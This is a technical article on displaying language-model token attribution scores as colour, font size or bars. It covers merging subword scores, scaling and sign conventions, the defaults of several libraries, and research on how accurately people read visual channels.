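# Showing the importance of words in a text: how well people read colour, font size and bars

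## Token scores and the ways to draw them

A language model takes in a text as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and computes an output from them, such as a label, a translation or an answer. Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the input tokens. Engineers and auditors use it to see what a model relied on, and they mostly view the result as the original text with each word coloured, enlarged or paired with a bar according to its share of the credit. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) shows two requests for legal advice this way, with darker shades on the words that mattered more to the model's answer. The dark shade falls on the alleged crime in one request and on the person's name in the other. The name should be irrelevant, so an auditor who notices this has a reason to investigate.

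### Tokens and their scores

The units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models work with parts of words because no fixed vocabulary can hold every word that people write. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) solved this problem for machine translation by adapting a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, joins the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a training text into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Common words end up as one symbol, while rare words stay in pieces. In a toy example, after learning from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the algorithm splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Byte pair encoding is now one of the dominant choices for large language models, including the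 GPT family, according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026). Because its splits depend on frequency, they may not fall where a reader would divide the word.

An attribution score, which some papers call saliency, measures how much one token contributed to a model's output. For example, a sentiment model might classify this line from a restaurant review as positive or negative: "The waiter was unfriendly but so funny." If its vocabulary contains "un" and "friendly" but not "unfriendly", the sentence has nine tokens. Their scores towards "positive", invented for this example, are: "The" (0.02), "waiter" (0.05), "was" (−0.03), "un" (−0.35), "friendly" (−0.20), "but" (0.10), "so" (0.25), "funny" (0.50) and the full stop (0.05). Tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards "positive", and those with negative scores pushed it towards "negative".

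Integrated gradients and SHAP are two common ways to compute such scores, and both compare the output on the real sentence with a reference output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the reference is a blank text whose embeddings are all zero. A program moves from the blank text to the real one in small equal steps, usually 20 to 300, and at each step measures how fast the output changes as each number changes (the gradient). Each number's contribution is its average gradient times the total change in that number, and a token's score is the sum of the contributions within its embedding. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the output expected when no tokens are known.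 The program then reveals the tokens one by one and records how far each shifts the expected output. The shift depends on which tokens were revealed earlier, so the SHAP score is an average over all possible orders. Nine tokens already have 362,880 orders, so programs approximate the average for longer texts.

With either method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. The nine scores above sum to 0.39, so the output for "positive" would be 0.39 above the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the sum matches this difference, and using more steps if it doesn't. It makes sense to do this before drawing the scores.

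### From a number to something visible

An encoding turns a token's score into something visible. Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016), in *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, describe it as a function from a token's value to a visual attribute. They list the attributes that are easy to change in running text: letter or background colour, bold, italics, underlines and font size. Bars next to the words can also show the scores, without changing the text itself.

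A visual channel is a visible property that represents a value, such as position, length, angle, area, lightness or saturation (how vivid a colour is). An encoding can use several channels at once, whether or not the designer intended it. For example, a larger font increases a word's height, width and area.

The table below applies a simple version of each of the three main displays to the example. A score of 0.50 gets the full colour, 24-point letters and a 10 mm bar, while a score of zero gets white, 12-point letters and no bar. The table uses the original tokens and scores, though a designer might first merge "un" and "friendly" into one word or rescale the scores.

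| Token | Score | Background | Font size | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | blue, 4% | 12.5 pt | 0.4 mm up |
| waiter | 0.05 | blue, 10% | 13.2 pt | 1 mm up |
| was | −0.03 | red, 6% | 12.7 pt | 0.6 mm down |
| un | −0.35 | red, 70% | 20.4 pt | 7 mm down |
| friendly | −0.20 | red, 40% | 16.8 pt | 4 mm down |
| but | 0.10 | blue, 20% | 14.4 pt | 2 mm up |
| so | 0.25 | blue, 50% | 18 pt | 5 mm up |
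| funny | 0.50 | blue, 100% | 24 pt | 10 mm up |
| . | 0.05 | blue, 10% | 13.2 pt | 1 mm up |

Coloured backgrounds turn the sentence into a heat map. "Funny" stands on solid blue and "so" on a blue half as strong. "Unfriendly" changes from strong to paler red after its second letter, which may puzzle a reader who has never heard of tokens. The remaining words are close to white. Handler and colleagues use such a scale, with red and blue for opposite signs and white at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues colour the letters instead of the background, with red for positive scores, blue for negative ones and grey for zero. Colour conventions differ, so the display needs a legend.

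*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes a coloured map over the words as the most common form of attribution for text. The tool presented in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020), for example, has a module that draws heat maps of token scores. A newer tool, presented in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), computes integrated gradients and two other kinds of score for generated text. Each input token can influence each output token, so the scores form a grid, which the tool draws as an interactive heat map.

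In the font-size display, "funny" is the largest word, at about twice the height of "The". The next largest is "un", ahead of "so", even though "un" counted against "positive" and "so" counted for it. Size alone doesn't show whether a token counted for or against a label, so a designer who needs to show this has to add a second cue, such as colour. The display comes from the word cloud, which shows a text's words in different sizes, usually by frequency. Over 92% of the documents surveyed in *Word Clouds in the Wild* (2022) used font size to encode data.

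Bars leave the letters as they are. Each token gets a short vertical bar that rises from a shared line if the score is positive and hangs below it if the score is negative. "Funny" has a bar that rises 10 mm, "so" has one that rises 5 mm, and "un" has one that hangs 7 mm below the line. Schuff and colleagues, who drew bars for scores between 0 and 1, point to two differences from colour. The top and bottom of the bar's space give the reader fixed points for 1 and 0. Bars also have their own space, whereas a coloured background fills the space of the word, so a longer word receives more colour at the same score. However, bars require more space between lines of text, and the reader has to look back and forth between bar and word.

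### What the reader has to do

No one can rate these displays without knowing what the reader wants from the scores. Most uses come down to five reading tasks, each of which has a definite answer for the example:

- Find the largest. Which token did most to make the model judge the sentence positive? ("Funny", with 0.50.)
- Compare two. Did "so" contribute more than "but"? (Yes, 0.25 against 0.10.)
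- Rank. In what order do the tokens that pushed towards "positive" come? ("Funny", "so", "but", then "waiter" and the full stop level with each other, then "The".)
- Estimate a ratio. How many times as much as "so" did "funny" contribute? (Twice as much.)
- Judge a phrase as a whole. Did "so funny" outweigh "unfriendly"? (Yes, 0.75 against 0.55, if one may add up the parts.)

Experimenters usually test only one or two of these. In the user study of *StoryGem* (2025), a paper on a relative of the word cloud, participants picked the words they thought were most and least frequent in the original text, which tests finding the largest and smallest values. A good result would not show whether the same people could tell that one word was twice as frequent as another.

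With the font sizes in the table, a reader can find "funny" at once and put the positive tokens in order, at least where the steps are large enough to see, but cannot judge the ratios between scores correctly. "Funny" has 24-point letters and "so" has 18-point letters, a ratio of 1.33, while their scores have a ratio of 2, so even measuring the letters exactly would give the wrong answer. Making size proportional to the score would correct the ratio, but "The" would shrink to about one point, making the sentence unreadable. Comparing two words also depends on the layout. In word clouds, according to *Scattertext* (2017), it is difficult to compare the sizes of two words that are not side by side, and difficult to compare the colour strengths of any two.

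*Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 105 people on several tasks using the same set of visual channels. In one task, participants saw a single mark, such as a line or a square, and typed its value as a percentage of the maximum. In another, they saw a group of marks for a tenth of a second and reported whether one of them was different. Length was among the best channels for estimating values but only moderate for spotting the odd mark. Area was close to the worst for estimating values but had the highest detection rate, although the researchers caution that other cues in the pictures may have contributed to that rate. The marks were plain shapes, not words, but the result is still a warning against choosing a display because the top word stands out, since the property that makes "funny" easy to notice may be a poor guide to how much more it contributed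 than "so".

Judging a phrase differs from judging a word because none of the three displays shows a score for the whole phrase. The reader of "so funny" sees two blues, two sizes or two bars and has to combine them by eye. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, argue that this is closer to how people generally use graphics. People looking at a scatterplot mostly want the shape of the cloud and rarely the value of one point, so how accurately they read single values is a weak predictor of how well a display works. As evidence, they describe an experiment in which participants picked the odd one out among several colour-coded fields. With the same data and the same question, a scale of blues worked best when the odd field differed in a local detail, and a rainbow scale worked best when it differed in its overall distribution.

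That experiment used no text, so its ranking of colours may not hold for sentences. But the general point does apply to language, where meaning often belongs to groups of words. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) give the example of "New York" in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. Most attribution methods score "New" and "York" separately, while a reader takes the name as one thing.

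### Wrong scores and misread scores

A person can form a false belief about the model from a display either because the scores describe the model incorrectly or because the person misreads correct scores.

Attribution methods often disagree about which words mattered most to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Much of this disagreement comes from the assumptions built into each method, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0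 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Both methods they compare calculate correctly, but integrated gradients assign the whole rise to the first input, while averaging over orders, as SHAP does, assigns half to each.

A strange score can still be correct. When Sundararajan and colleagues examined a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. They took this to be a flaw in the model that the scores had correctly revealed. They also admit that it is generally hard to tell a model's errors from those of the attribution method. In the restaurant sentence, the −0.20 for "friendly" could accurately reflect a model that reads the word together with "un", or it could be an artefact of the method. Showing the score as a colour or a bar would not help readers decide which.

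Misreading happens after the scores are computed, when someone reads the display, and the encoding does affect it. A reader who believes that "so" contributed nearly as much as "funny" has misread the example even if every score in it is correct. To study misreading separately, Schuff and colleagues gave the words of 150 review sentences random scores, coloured them accordingly, and asked 50 people how important one word in each sentence was "to the model". The ratings mostly followed the colours, but they also shifted with features such as word length. No model had produced the scores, so a faulty attribution method could not have caused these shifts.

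## Preparing scores for display: merging, scaling and sign

Attribution methods return one number per token, often with no fixed upper limit. A display needs one number for each item it draws, within the range that its colours, font sizes or bars can show. Programs therefore merge and rescale scores, and sometimes drop some, before drawing. These steps can change which word looks most important, and a reader who sees only the picture cannot undo them.

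### Merging parts of words

In the restaurant sentence, "unfriendly" consists of two tokens, "un" (−0.35) and "friendly" (−0.20). Most readers will expect one colour or one bar for the whole word, so the designer needs a rule for merging the two scores. The table compares four rules that researchers and tools use.

| Rule | "unfriendly" | Largest score, ignoring sign | All scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
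| Sum | −0.55 | "unfriendly" | 0.39 |
| Largest absolute value, sign kept | −0.35 | "funny" (0.50) | 0.59 |
| Mean | −0.275 | "funny" (0.50) | 0.665 |
| Maximum | −0.20 | "funny" (0.50) | 0.74 |

The argument for summing is that the scores still add up afterwards, a property of SHAP and integrated gradients that *More Than Words* (2021) calls desirable. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of a word's tokens for this reason. In the example, only summing preserves the total of 0.39. After averaging, the word scores add up to 0.665. Readers also need scores they can add to tell whether "so funny" outweighed "unfriendly".

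Averaging is meant to keep a word from looking important just because it has many tokens. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) explain models that read documents as both text and images. They divide the summed score of a word with *n* tokens by *n*, so that larger groups of features don't gain importance from their size alone. This also makes the scores of words and pieces of an image comparable. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also averages token scores to get sentence scores.

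Averaging makes sense for comparing groups of very different sizes, but within a word it makes the score depend on how the tokenizer splits the word. If another tokenizer kept "unfriendly" whole and the model gave it −0.55, averaging would leave that score unchanged, but it halves the same contribution when the word is split in two. Rare words are split more often than common ones, so averaging tends to make them look weaker. The documentation for SHAP's *text plot*, a display in the Python library named after the method, includes a film review in which the two tokens of "lovable" have a total score of 2.385, second only to "But" with 2.49. Averaging would reduce "lovable" to 1.19 and put it behind "impressive" (2.222) and "is" (1.676).

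Taking the maximum keeps weak parts of a word from diluting a strong one. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this when comparing attribution methods with words that people had marked, so that the result doesn't depend on how words split. With signed scores, a plain maximum picks the least negative part, which is how "unfriendly" ends up at −0.20. Inseq, a library for models that generate text, avoids this by taking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign. Both versions understate a word whose score is spread over several parts. *DePass* (2025) notes that scores may disperse in this way, for example when "Catalonia" is split into "Catal" and "onia". It also gives a reason to leave tokens unmerged: a high score on one part can indicate what triggered the model's memory of the whole word.

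The rules differ even more when the parts have opposite signs. If "friendly" had a score of +0.20, the sum would be −0.15, while Inseq's rule would still give −0.35. The sum would give the correct net effect but hide that the two parts had opposite effects.

The choice of merging rule may matter less over many texts. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) merged token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt, and found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum. But in a single sentence, the rule can change which word scores highest.

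Another option is to score whole words from the start. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that SHAP-style methods can treat a group of tokens as one unit. The group's score may differ from the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose an output rises by 1 only when "was", "un" and "friendly" are all present. If the three tokens are scored separately, each gets a third, so the scores for "un" and "friendly" add up to two thirds. When "unfriendly" is scored as one unit, it and "was" get half each.

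Some evidence from speech suggests that scoring whole words gives more consistent results. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine versions of a model that differed only in their random seeds, then checked whether the top 20% of scores fell on the same parts of a recording in each version. For tasks that depend on particular words, such as recognising a spoken command, typical agreement never exceeded 0.6 when they averaged fine-grained scores over each word. Agreement was much higher when they silenced whole words and measured the change in output. Silencing whole words didn't consistently help with identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender, where the cues run through the whole recording. Text tokens are far coarser than the study's 10-millisecond slices of sound, so the gain for text may be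 smaller.

For scores that add up, the arguments for using the sum are the strongest, although none of them comes from a test with readers. Summing works less well for long stretches of text. SHAP's text plot automatically merges neighbouring tokens into one chunk if they interact strongly or if the program never tested them separately. In one of its examples, a chunk of 82 tokens totals 1.306, or about 0.016 per token. In a copy of the plotting code on Hugging Face, the total determines the colour, so the whole passage gets the same colour as a single strong word.

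### Scaling scores to the range of the display

Normalisation means rescaling scores to the range that the display can show, which requires deciding which score gets the full colour. This choice matters for a second sentence from the same review, "We sat by the window." Suppose its words hardly affected the model's output, with scores of 0.05 for "window", 0.01 for "We", −0.01 for "the" and zero for everything else. The table shows how strong the colour would be under four kinds of scaling, with the scores for the parts of "unfriendly" added together.

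| Word | Score | Largest in its sentence = 100% | Largest in both sentences = 100% | Fixed range, 1 = 100% | Share of its sentence's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfriendly | −0.55 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 35% |
| funny | 0.50 | 91% | 91% | 50% | 32% |
| so | 0.25 | 45% | 45% | 25% | 16% |
| window | 0.05 | 100% | 9% | 5% | 71% |

When the program divides by the largest score in each sentence, "window" gets a stronger colour than "funny", although its score is a tenth as large. "Window" would likewise get the largest font or the tallest bar. This scaling uses the full range of colours and works well for finding the top word within one sentence. But it always gives some word the strongest colour, even when all the scores in the sentence are close to zero.

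Dividing by the sum of all absolute scores is worse for comparing sentences. It gives "window" 71% and "unfriendly" only 35%, because the scores of the other words in the "window" sentence add up to very little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this scaling to put several attribution methods on a common scale. Some of those methods produce negative scores, and the size of integrated gradients depends on the scale of the embeddings. The scaling is reasonable for that purpose, but its results are shares of a total and no longer show how strongly the model reacted.

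A shared colour range makes sentences comparable as long as the program draws them together. SHAP's text plot uses one range for all the texts in a single call. In its example with three film reviews, the largest absolute scores are 1.306, 2.169 and 1.598. Each review would contain a passage at full colour strength if plotted alone, but when the three are plotted together, the top passages of the first and third reviews drop to 60% and 74%. Screenshots from separate runs are therefore not comparable unless the designer sets the limit by hand.

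Early versions of InterpretML, a library for models that people can inspect, scaled each heat map separately. In *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*, a discussion on GitHub, its developers explain that many users overestimated weak effects because every plot had bright colours, and some spent a long time on differences of about 0.05. The developers therefore switched to one range for all plots. A user complained that the new plots had too little contrast, and the developers agreed that real detail was now easy to miss. They suggested a compromise, with one fixed range for main effects and another for interactions. These heat maps show pairs of variables, not text, and the developers were reporting an impression, not a measurement. Still, readers could easily make the same mistake with the "window" sentence.

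A fixed range keeps a word's colour from depending on the other words in the text, but it has to suit the units of the scores. DIANNA, another explanation library, uses −1 to 1 for every text unless the user changes it, and so does Treescope's *text_on_color*, a function that puts a coloured background behind text. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, doesn't rescale text scores, and treats anything below −1 as −1 and anything above 1 as 1. Such a range suits scores that divide up a probability. The scores for SHAP's film reviews are in logits, a transformed version of the probability that has no upper limit. If someone passed the scores of the "lovable" review to Captum unchanged, "But", "lovable", "impressive", "is" and "still," would all get the same full green, although their scores run from 2.49 down to 1.319. Designers can avoid this by first computing scores for a large sample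 of texts, then choosing a range that covers nearly all the scores.

Clipping, or cutting scores off at a limit, can be useful when one score is much larger than the others. If "funny" had a score of 5.00 instead of 0.50, dividing all the scores by it would leave "unfriendly" with 11% of the full colour and "so" with 5%. Clipping at 0.55 would make both visible again, but "funny" would then look no stronger than "unfriendly", though its score is nine times as large. Clipped words therefore need a mark or a printed number.

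For images, Captum chooses the limit automatically. It adds up the absolute scores from smallest to largest until the sum reaches 98% of the total, then gives full colour to the score at that point and every score above it. This rule would rarely have any effect on text, because it clips the top score only if that score makes up no more than 2% of the total, which is impossible with fewer than 50 scores. In the restaurant sentence, "unfriendly" makes up 35% of the total.

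Merging should come before scaling. Suppose a designer first divides the original token scores by the largest, 0.50, and then sums the parts of "unfriendly". The result is −0.70 − 0.40 = −1.10, which Captum would clip to −1. "Unfriendly" and "funny" would then both be at the limit, and readers could not see that their scores differ in size.

### Positive and negative scores

A display that keeps the sign needs a range with zero exactly in the middle, or a colour scale that treats zero separately. A common method of rescaling, which maps the smallest number to 0 and the largest to 1, does neither. In the restaurant sentence, −0.55 would become 0, 0.50 would become 1, and a word with no effect would land at 0.52. On a scale from white to blue, "unfriendly" would get no colour and "waiter" would look fairly important.

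Even with a symmetrical range, positive and negative scores of the same size can get different lightness values. Captum's full green has a lightness of 50% in the colour code that web browsers use, but its full red has a lightness of 60%. "Unfriendly" at −0.55 therefore gets 78% and "funny" at 0.50 gets 75%, so the score further from zero has the lighter background. This asymmetry is in the colour values themselves, separate from any difference in how people perceive red and green.

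Some programs remove the sign. Aleph Alpha's *Source code for aleph_alpha_client.explanation* offers a choice between taking absolute values and squaring the scores. Absolute values keep the ratios between sizes, but squaring changes them. For example, "funny" has twice the score of "so", but its square is four times as large.

The sign can also disappear earlier, when a program combines the contributions from a token's embedding into one score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of combining *d* such contributions, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ with *n* = *d*:

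- the mean, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) / *d*
- the L2 norm, √(*u*₁² + … + *u*ₙ²)

If a token has two contributions, 0.3 and −0.4, their sum is −0.1 and their mean is −0.05, so the token counted slightly against the output. Their L2 norm is 0.5, which is large because both contributions are large. An L2 norm can never be negative.

Inseq has used the L2 norm by default for gradient methods since version 0.3.3, according to the release notes reprinted in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*. It then rescales the scores to sum to one for each generated token. The developers cite evidence that such scores describe transformer models well, and argue that positive shares are easier to understand as individual contributions. These scores may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model reacted to a person's name. Finding out whether "unfriendly" counted against "positive" requires a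 method that keeps the sign, because colour cannot restore the sign once it has been removed.

### Thresholds and legends

Hiding small scores makes a text look less busy, but it also hides part of the total. In the restaurant sentence, a threshold of 0.06 would leave only "unfriendly", "but", "so" and "funny" coloured. Their scores add up to 0.30, while the full sentence adds up to 0.39, so almost a quarter of the total would be hidden. The loss can be larger in a long document. Two hundred words scoring 0.005 each add up to 1.00, twice the score of "funny", and this threshold would hide them all.

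A threshold relative to the largest score has the same weakness as scaling by sentence, because "window" would always pass it. A fixed threshold would correctly leave that sentence blank. Programs may also hide small scores by accident. Captum rounds its colours to whole percentages of lightness, so positive scores below 0.02 and negative scores above −0.025 appear pure white.

A legend should therefore give the score that full colour represents, the threshold if there is one, and the output that the scores refer to. Captum's legend has no numbers, only three coloured squares marked "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive". These words are easy to misread in sentiment analysis. If the scores explain the label "negative", then "unfriendly" supports that label and is coloured green, which the legend marks as "Positive". Captum prints the label in a separate column, but the reader has to make the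 connection. DIANNA solves the problem of scale with a numbered colour bar. Readers may still overestimate scores when there is a legend, since the InterpretML developers found it easy to miss the absolute size of a scale when the colours were bright.

### What current tools do by default

*Interpreto* (2025) introduces a newer open-source library for interpreting language models, which covers both classification and text generation. On its *integrated gradients* page, the default is one score per word, averaged over the word's tokens, with the sum, the maximum and Inseq's signed version as alternatives. However, a comment in its *attribution walkthrough* gives separate tokens as the default, so it is safer for designers to set both the unit and the merging rule themselves. According to the *Visualizations* page, the library then normalises the size of the scores unless the user turns this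 off.

The table compares the drawing functions of five libraries.

| Tool and date checked | Encoding | Scaling | Sign | Exact numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, June 2026 | Background colour | None; clips at −1 and 1 | Green positive, red negative | None per word; one total per text |
| SHAP, undated documentation | Background colour, with a bar chart above the text | Largest absolute score in the text, or in all texts plotted together | Red positive, blue negative | Hidden at first; a click shows them |
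| Inseq, May 2024 | Table with coloured cells or numbers | Largest score among the results drawn together | Red and blue for opposite signs; gradient methods give only positive scores by default | Printed in every cell |
| Interpreto, March 2026 | Coloured tokens | Normalises by default | Red positive, blue negative | No option listed |
| DIANNA, June 2026 | Background colour | Fixed range, −1 to 1 | Red positive, blue negative, white at zero | Colour bar only |

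All five use colour for token scores, but they would draw the same sentence differently. With the merged scores of the restaurant sentence, "funny" would have about half the full colour in Captum and DIANNA and 91% in SHAP. It would be green in Captum and red in the other two. Someone who switches tools could easily mistake these for differences between models.

When these libraries go beyond colour, they mostly add a second display. SHAP places a chart called a force plot above its coloured text, showing the scores as red and blue segments along a number line that leads to the model's output. Pointing at a passage or its segment underlines the other. The documentation describes this chart as much more quantitative than the colours. Interpreto also draws bars, but uses them to rank concepts, which are higher-level features learned from the model's internal activity.

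Inseq also has a plain-text display that works without colour. Version 0.6.0 added a command that shows which generated words depended on earlier context. In the example from the release notes, the context is "George was sick yesterday", and the model completes "His colleagues asked him to come" with "to the hospital". The program puts braces around "hospital" and prints its score, 0.548, next to it. The other generated words fall below the threshold of 0.428 and stay unmarked. The output also includes the threshold, so the reader can tell that unmarked words scored below it.

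## Which visual properties people read accurately

Readers have to recover the merged and scaled scores from colours, sizes or bars, and they do this more accurately with some visual channels than with others. Researchers have measured the differences for four decades, almost always with plain charts or single marks instead of words. Their results are a reasonable guide to which channel to try for a given reading task, but they don't reliably predict how large the errors will be in a real sentence.

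Readings can be biased or imprecise. Suppose several people look at a bar that is half as long as its neighbour. Their readings are biased if they all put it at 60%, and unbiased but imprecise if their answers average 50% but range from 30% to 70%. A designer can sometimes correct a bias by changing the encoding, but imprecision is much harder to remove.

### Perceived size and actual size

The psychologist S. S. Stevens described one kind of bias with a power law:

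*p* = *k* × *x*ᵃ

Here *x* is the actual size of something, *p* is its perceived size, *k* is a constant that depends on the units, and *a* is an exponent that depends on the property. When someone compares two sizes, *k* cancels out:

*p*₁ / *p*₂ = (*x*₁ / *x*₂)ᵃ

If the exponent *a* is 1, people perceive ratios accurately. If it is below 1, ratios look smaller than they are. *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) summarises a review of many such experiments, in which the exponent tends to be close to 1 for length, below 1 for area and lower still for volume. The University of Washington's *CSE442 Perception* lecture slides give exponents of 0.87 for area, from a 1971 study of map symbols, and 0.33 for brightness.

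If a designer puts a circle beside each word of the restaurant sentence, with an area proportional to the word's score, the circle for "funny" (0.50) has twice the area of the circle for "so" (0.25). With an exponent of 0.87, it looks only about 1.83 times as large (2 to the power 0.87), so "so" seems to have contributed 55% as much as "funny" instead of 50%. With bars and an exponent of 1, the bar for "funny" would look twice as long. The exponent for brightness would reduce the ratio to 1.26, but it applies to light intensity, which is not proportional to the colour percentages in a heat map.

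A designer could try to cancel the bias by exaggerating the difference, giving one circle 2.22 times the area of another to make it look twice as large. Cleveland and McGill advise against this, partly because the exponent varies from person to person. They also point out that a biased channel isn't necessarily less accurate overall, although they suspect that whatever causes the bias also causes other errors.

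### The ranking of channels

Cleveland and McGill, two statisticians at Bell Laboratories, used this kind of evidence and their own experience with graphs to rank ten visual judgements from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

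Bars that rise from a shared baseline rank highest for accuracy, because readers can compare the positions of their ends. When bars start at different heights, readers can compare only their lengths. In running text, bars can share a baseline only if their words are on the same line.

A frame around each bar, showing its maximum height, moves unaligned bars from the third rank to the second. Cleveland and McGill explain this with Weber's law, according to which people notice a difference when it is large enough relative to the things they are comparing. Bars of 9 mm and 9.5 mm differ by less than 6%, which is hard to see. If each bar stands in a 10 mm frame, the empty parts measure 1 mm and 0.5 mm, and one is clearly twice the other.

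They then tested part of the ranking in two experiments, each with usable answers from 51 people. In the first, participants looked at two marked bars or segments in a bar chart, said which was smaller, and made a quick visual estimate of what percentage it was of the larger. Some pairs stood on a common scale, while others were segments of stacked bars that started at different heights. In the second, participants saw sets of five numbers as bar charts and as pie charts, and estimated each value as a percentage of the largest.

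The researchers scored each answer with this formula:

error = log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

If the true value is 50%, an answer of 54% scores 2.04 and an answer of 58% scores 3.02, so doubling the error adds about one point. The formula adds 1/8 to the error because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a perfect answer scores −3.

Converted back to percentage points, the typical error in the first experiment was about 2.5 to 3.5 for positions and 5 to 6.5 for lengths. In the second experiment, it was about 2 for bars and 4 for pie slices. Errors of 16 points or more were 5.3 times as frequent with lengths as with positions, and 7.3 times as frequent with pie slices as with bars. People with technical training did no better than people without it.

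These experiments covered position, length and angle, so the rankings of area and colour still rested on theory. A follow-up by Cleveland and McGill, *An experiment in graphical perception* (1986), included area and found the expected order: position, length, angle and slope, then area. Colour went without such a test for much longer. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021), McColeman, Yang and colleagues knew of no measurement of how well people judge ratios between lightness values, and cited expert opinion that the error would be high. Teachers still present such rankings as a basis for design. For example, Koop's university slides, *Tabular Data* (2026), show a textbook version with position at the top and colour below area.

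The ranking is for judging how much larger one value is than another, which is harder than judging which is larger. In the first experiment, where the smaller value was between 18% and 83% of the larger, participants got the order wrong only four times in more than 2,500 judgements. A reader who only wants to know whether "so" (0.25) contributed more than "but" (0.10) should therefore do well with either kind of bar. The choice of bar matters more when the reader wants to know the ratio.

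Errors also grew when the bars were further apart, even on a common scale. The gap between the bars was zero for the most accurate position judgements, 2.8 cm for the next and 5.6 cm for the least accurate. In a sentence, the words a reader wants to compare may be at opposite ends of the line.

### The online replication

Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the experiment with online workers who used their own screens. They collected about 50 answers for each of 70 charts and found the same order of accuracy for positions and lengths. They also tested pie slices and circles with the same question. People judged circles less accurately than pie slices, and both less accurately than positions. They judged pie slices no less accurately than lengths, although theory had suggested otherwise. As in the original, participants almost never confused the larger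 value with the smaller, doing so in 14 of 3,481 answers across all the visual properties tested.

People may misjudge area because they compare the sides of shapes instead. If one square has twice the area of another, its sides are only 1.41 times as long. The results of a second experiment fit this explanation. Heer and Bostock asked for the same estimate with rectangles of different shapes, and the errors were largest when both rectangles were squares.

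They also varied the height of bar and line charts with a scale from 0 to 100. People made larger errors with charts 40 pixels tall than with taller ones, but increasing the height beyond 80 pixels did not clearly help. The 10 mm bars in the restaurant example would be about 38 pixels tall at the standard web resolution of 96 pixels per inch. People may therefore read bars small enough to fit between lines of text less accurately than position's first-place ranking suggests.

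### Redrawing several values from memory

Most of these experiments asked about two values at a time, but a sentence contains many. McColeman and colleagues tested what people retain from a larger set. Their 49 participants saw two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second, followed by a quarter of a second of blank screen. They then redrew the values in another part of the screen by moving the mouse up and down. The researchers used six displays:

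- bars on a common baseline (position)
- a line chart (position)
- bars at random heights (length)
- circles (area)
- squares from grey to white (lightness)
- rotated line segments (angle)

The old ranking did not hold even with two marks, and the new order depended on the number of marks and the measure. People generally redrew both kinds of bars with low bias and small errors. They redrew circles with surprising consistency but more bias. Performance with lightness stayed fairly good as marks were added, but performance with angle worsened, and angle seemed most useful with only two marks. People did badly with the line chart, although it shows values by position.

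The number of marks affected accuracy about ten times as much as the channel did. A single redrawn value had an estimated 71% chance of being closer to the true value with two marks than with eight. Participants also drew small values too large and large values too small. If the same happens with text, someone who glances at a sentence and looks away will remember "funny" as less dominant than it was.

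This experiment challenges the ranking less than it first seems to. Readers of a heat map can usually look again, so memory matters mainly when the words are far apart or on different pages. The response method also favoured some displays, because moving a mouse upwards is a natural way to draw a bar but an awkward way to rotate a line. Still, the size of the effect suggests that a designer may gain more by putting two explanations on the same screen than by changing the visual property that shows importance.

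### Estimating, telling apart and noticing

Charts combine several visual cues, so it is hard to measure how well people read any one of them in an experiment with charts. In an August 2026 study, Lee and colleagues removed the axes, labels and gridlines and kept only a square frame. They tested how well people read position, length, tilt, area, curvature, lightness and saturation in four tasks.

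When people estimated the value of a single mark, the typical errors, converted back from logarithms, were about 9 percentage points for tilt, 11 for length, 12 for curvature, 15 for saturation, 19 for area and 21 for lightness. A point on a line, judged from one end, was about as accurate as tilt. These results finally gave colour a measured rank, near the bottom, although people read saturation more accurately than area. The log scores are not comparable with those from 1984 because, before taking logarithms, Cleveland and McGill added 1/8 to errors in percentage points, whereas Lee and colleagues added it to errors as fractions of the range, where it equals 12.5 points.

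People read area badly mainly because of bias. The best-fitting exponent was 0.424, so a square with 25% of the maximum area looked like about 56%. Someone judging by side length would say 50%. Correcting for this bias reduced the typical error for area from 19 points to about 9, but the same adjustment improved lightness and saturation by less than one point. Rescaling the scores might therefore help with circles or squares, but it is unlikely to make colours much easier to read.

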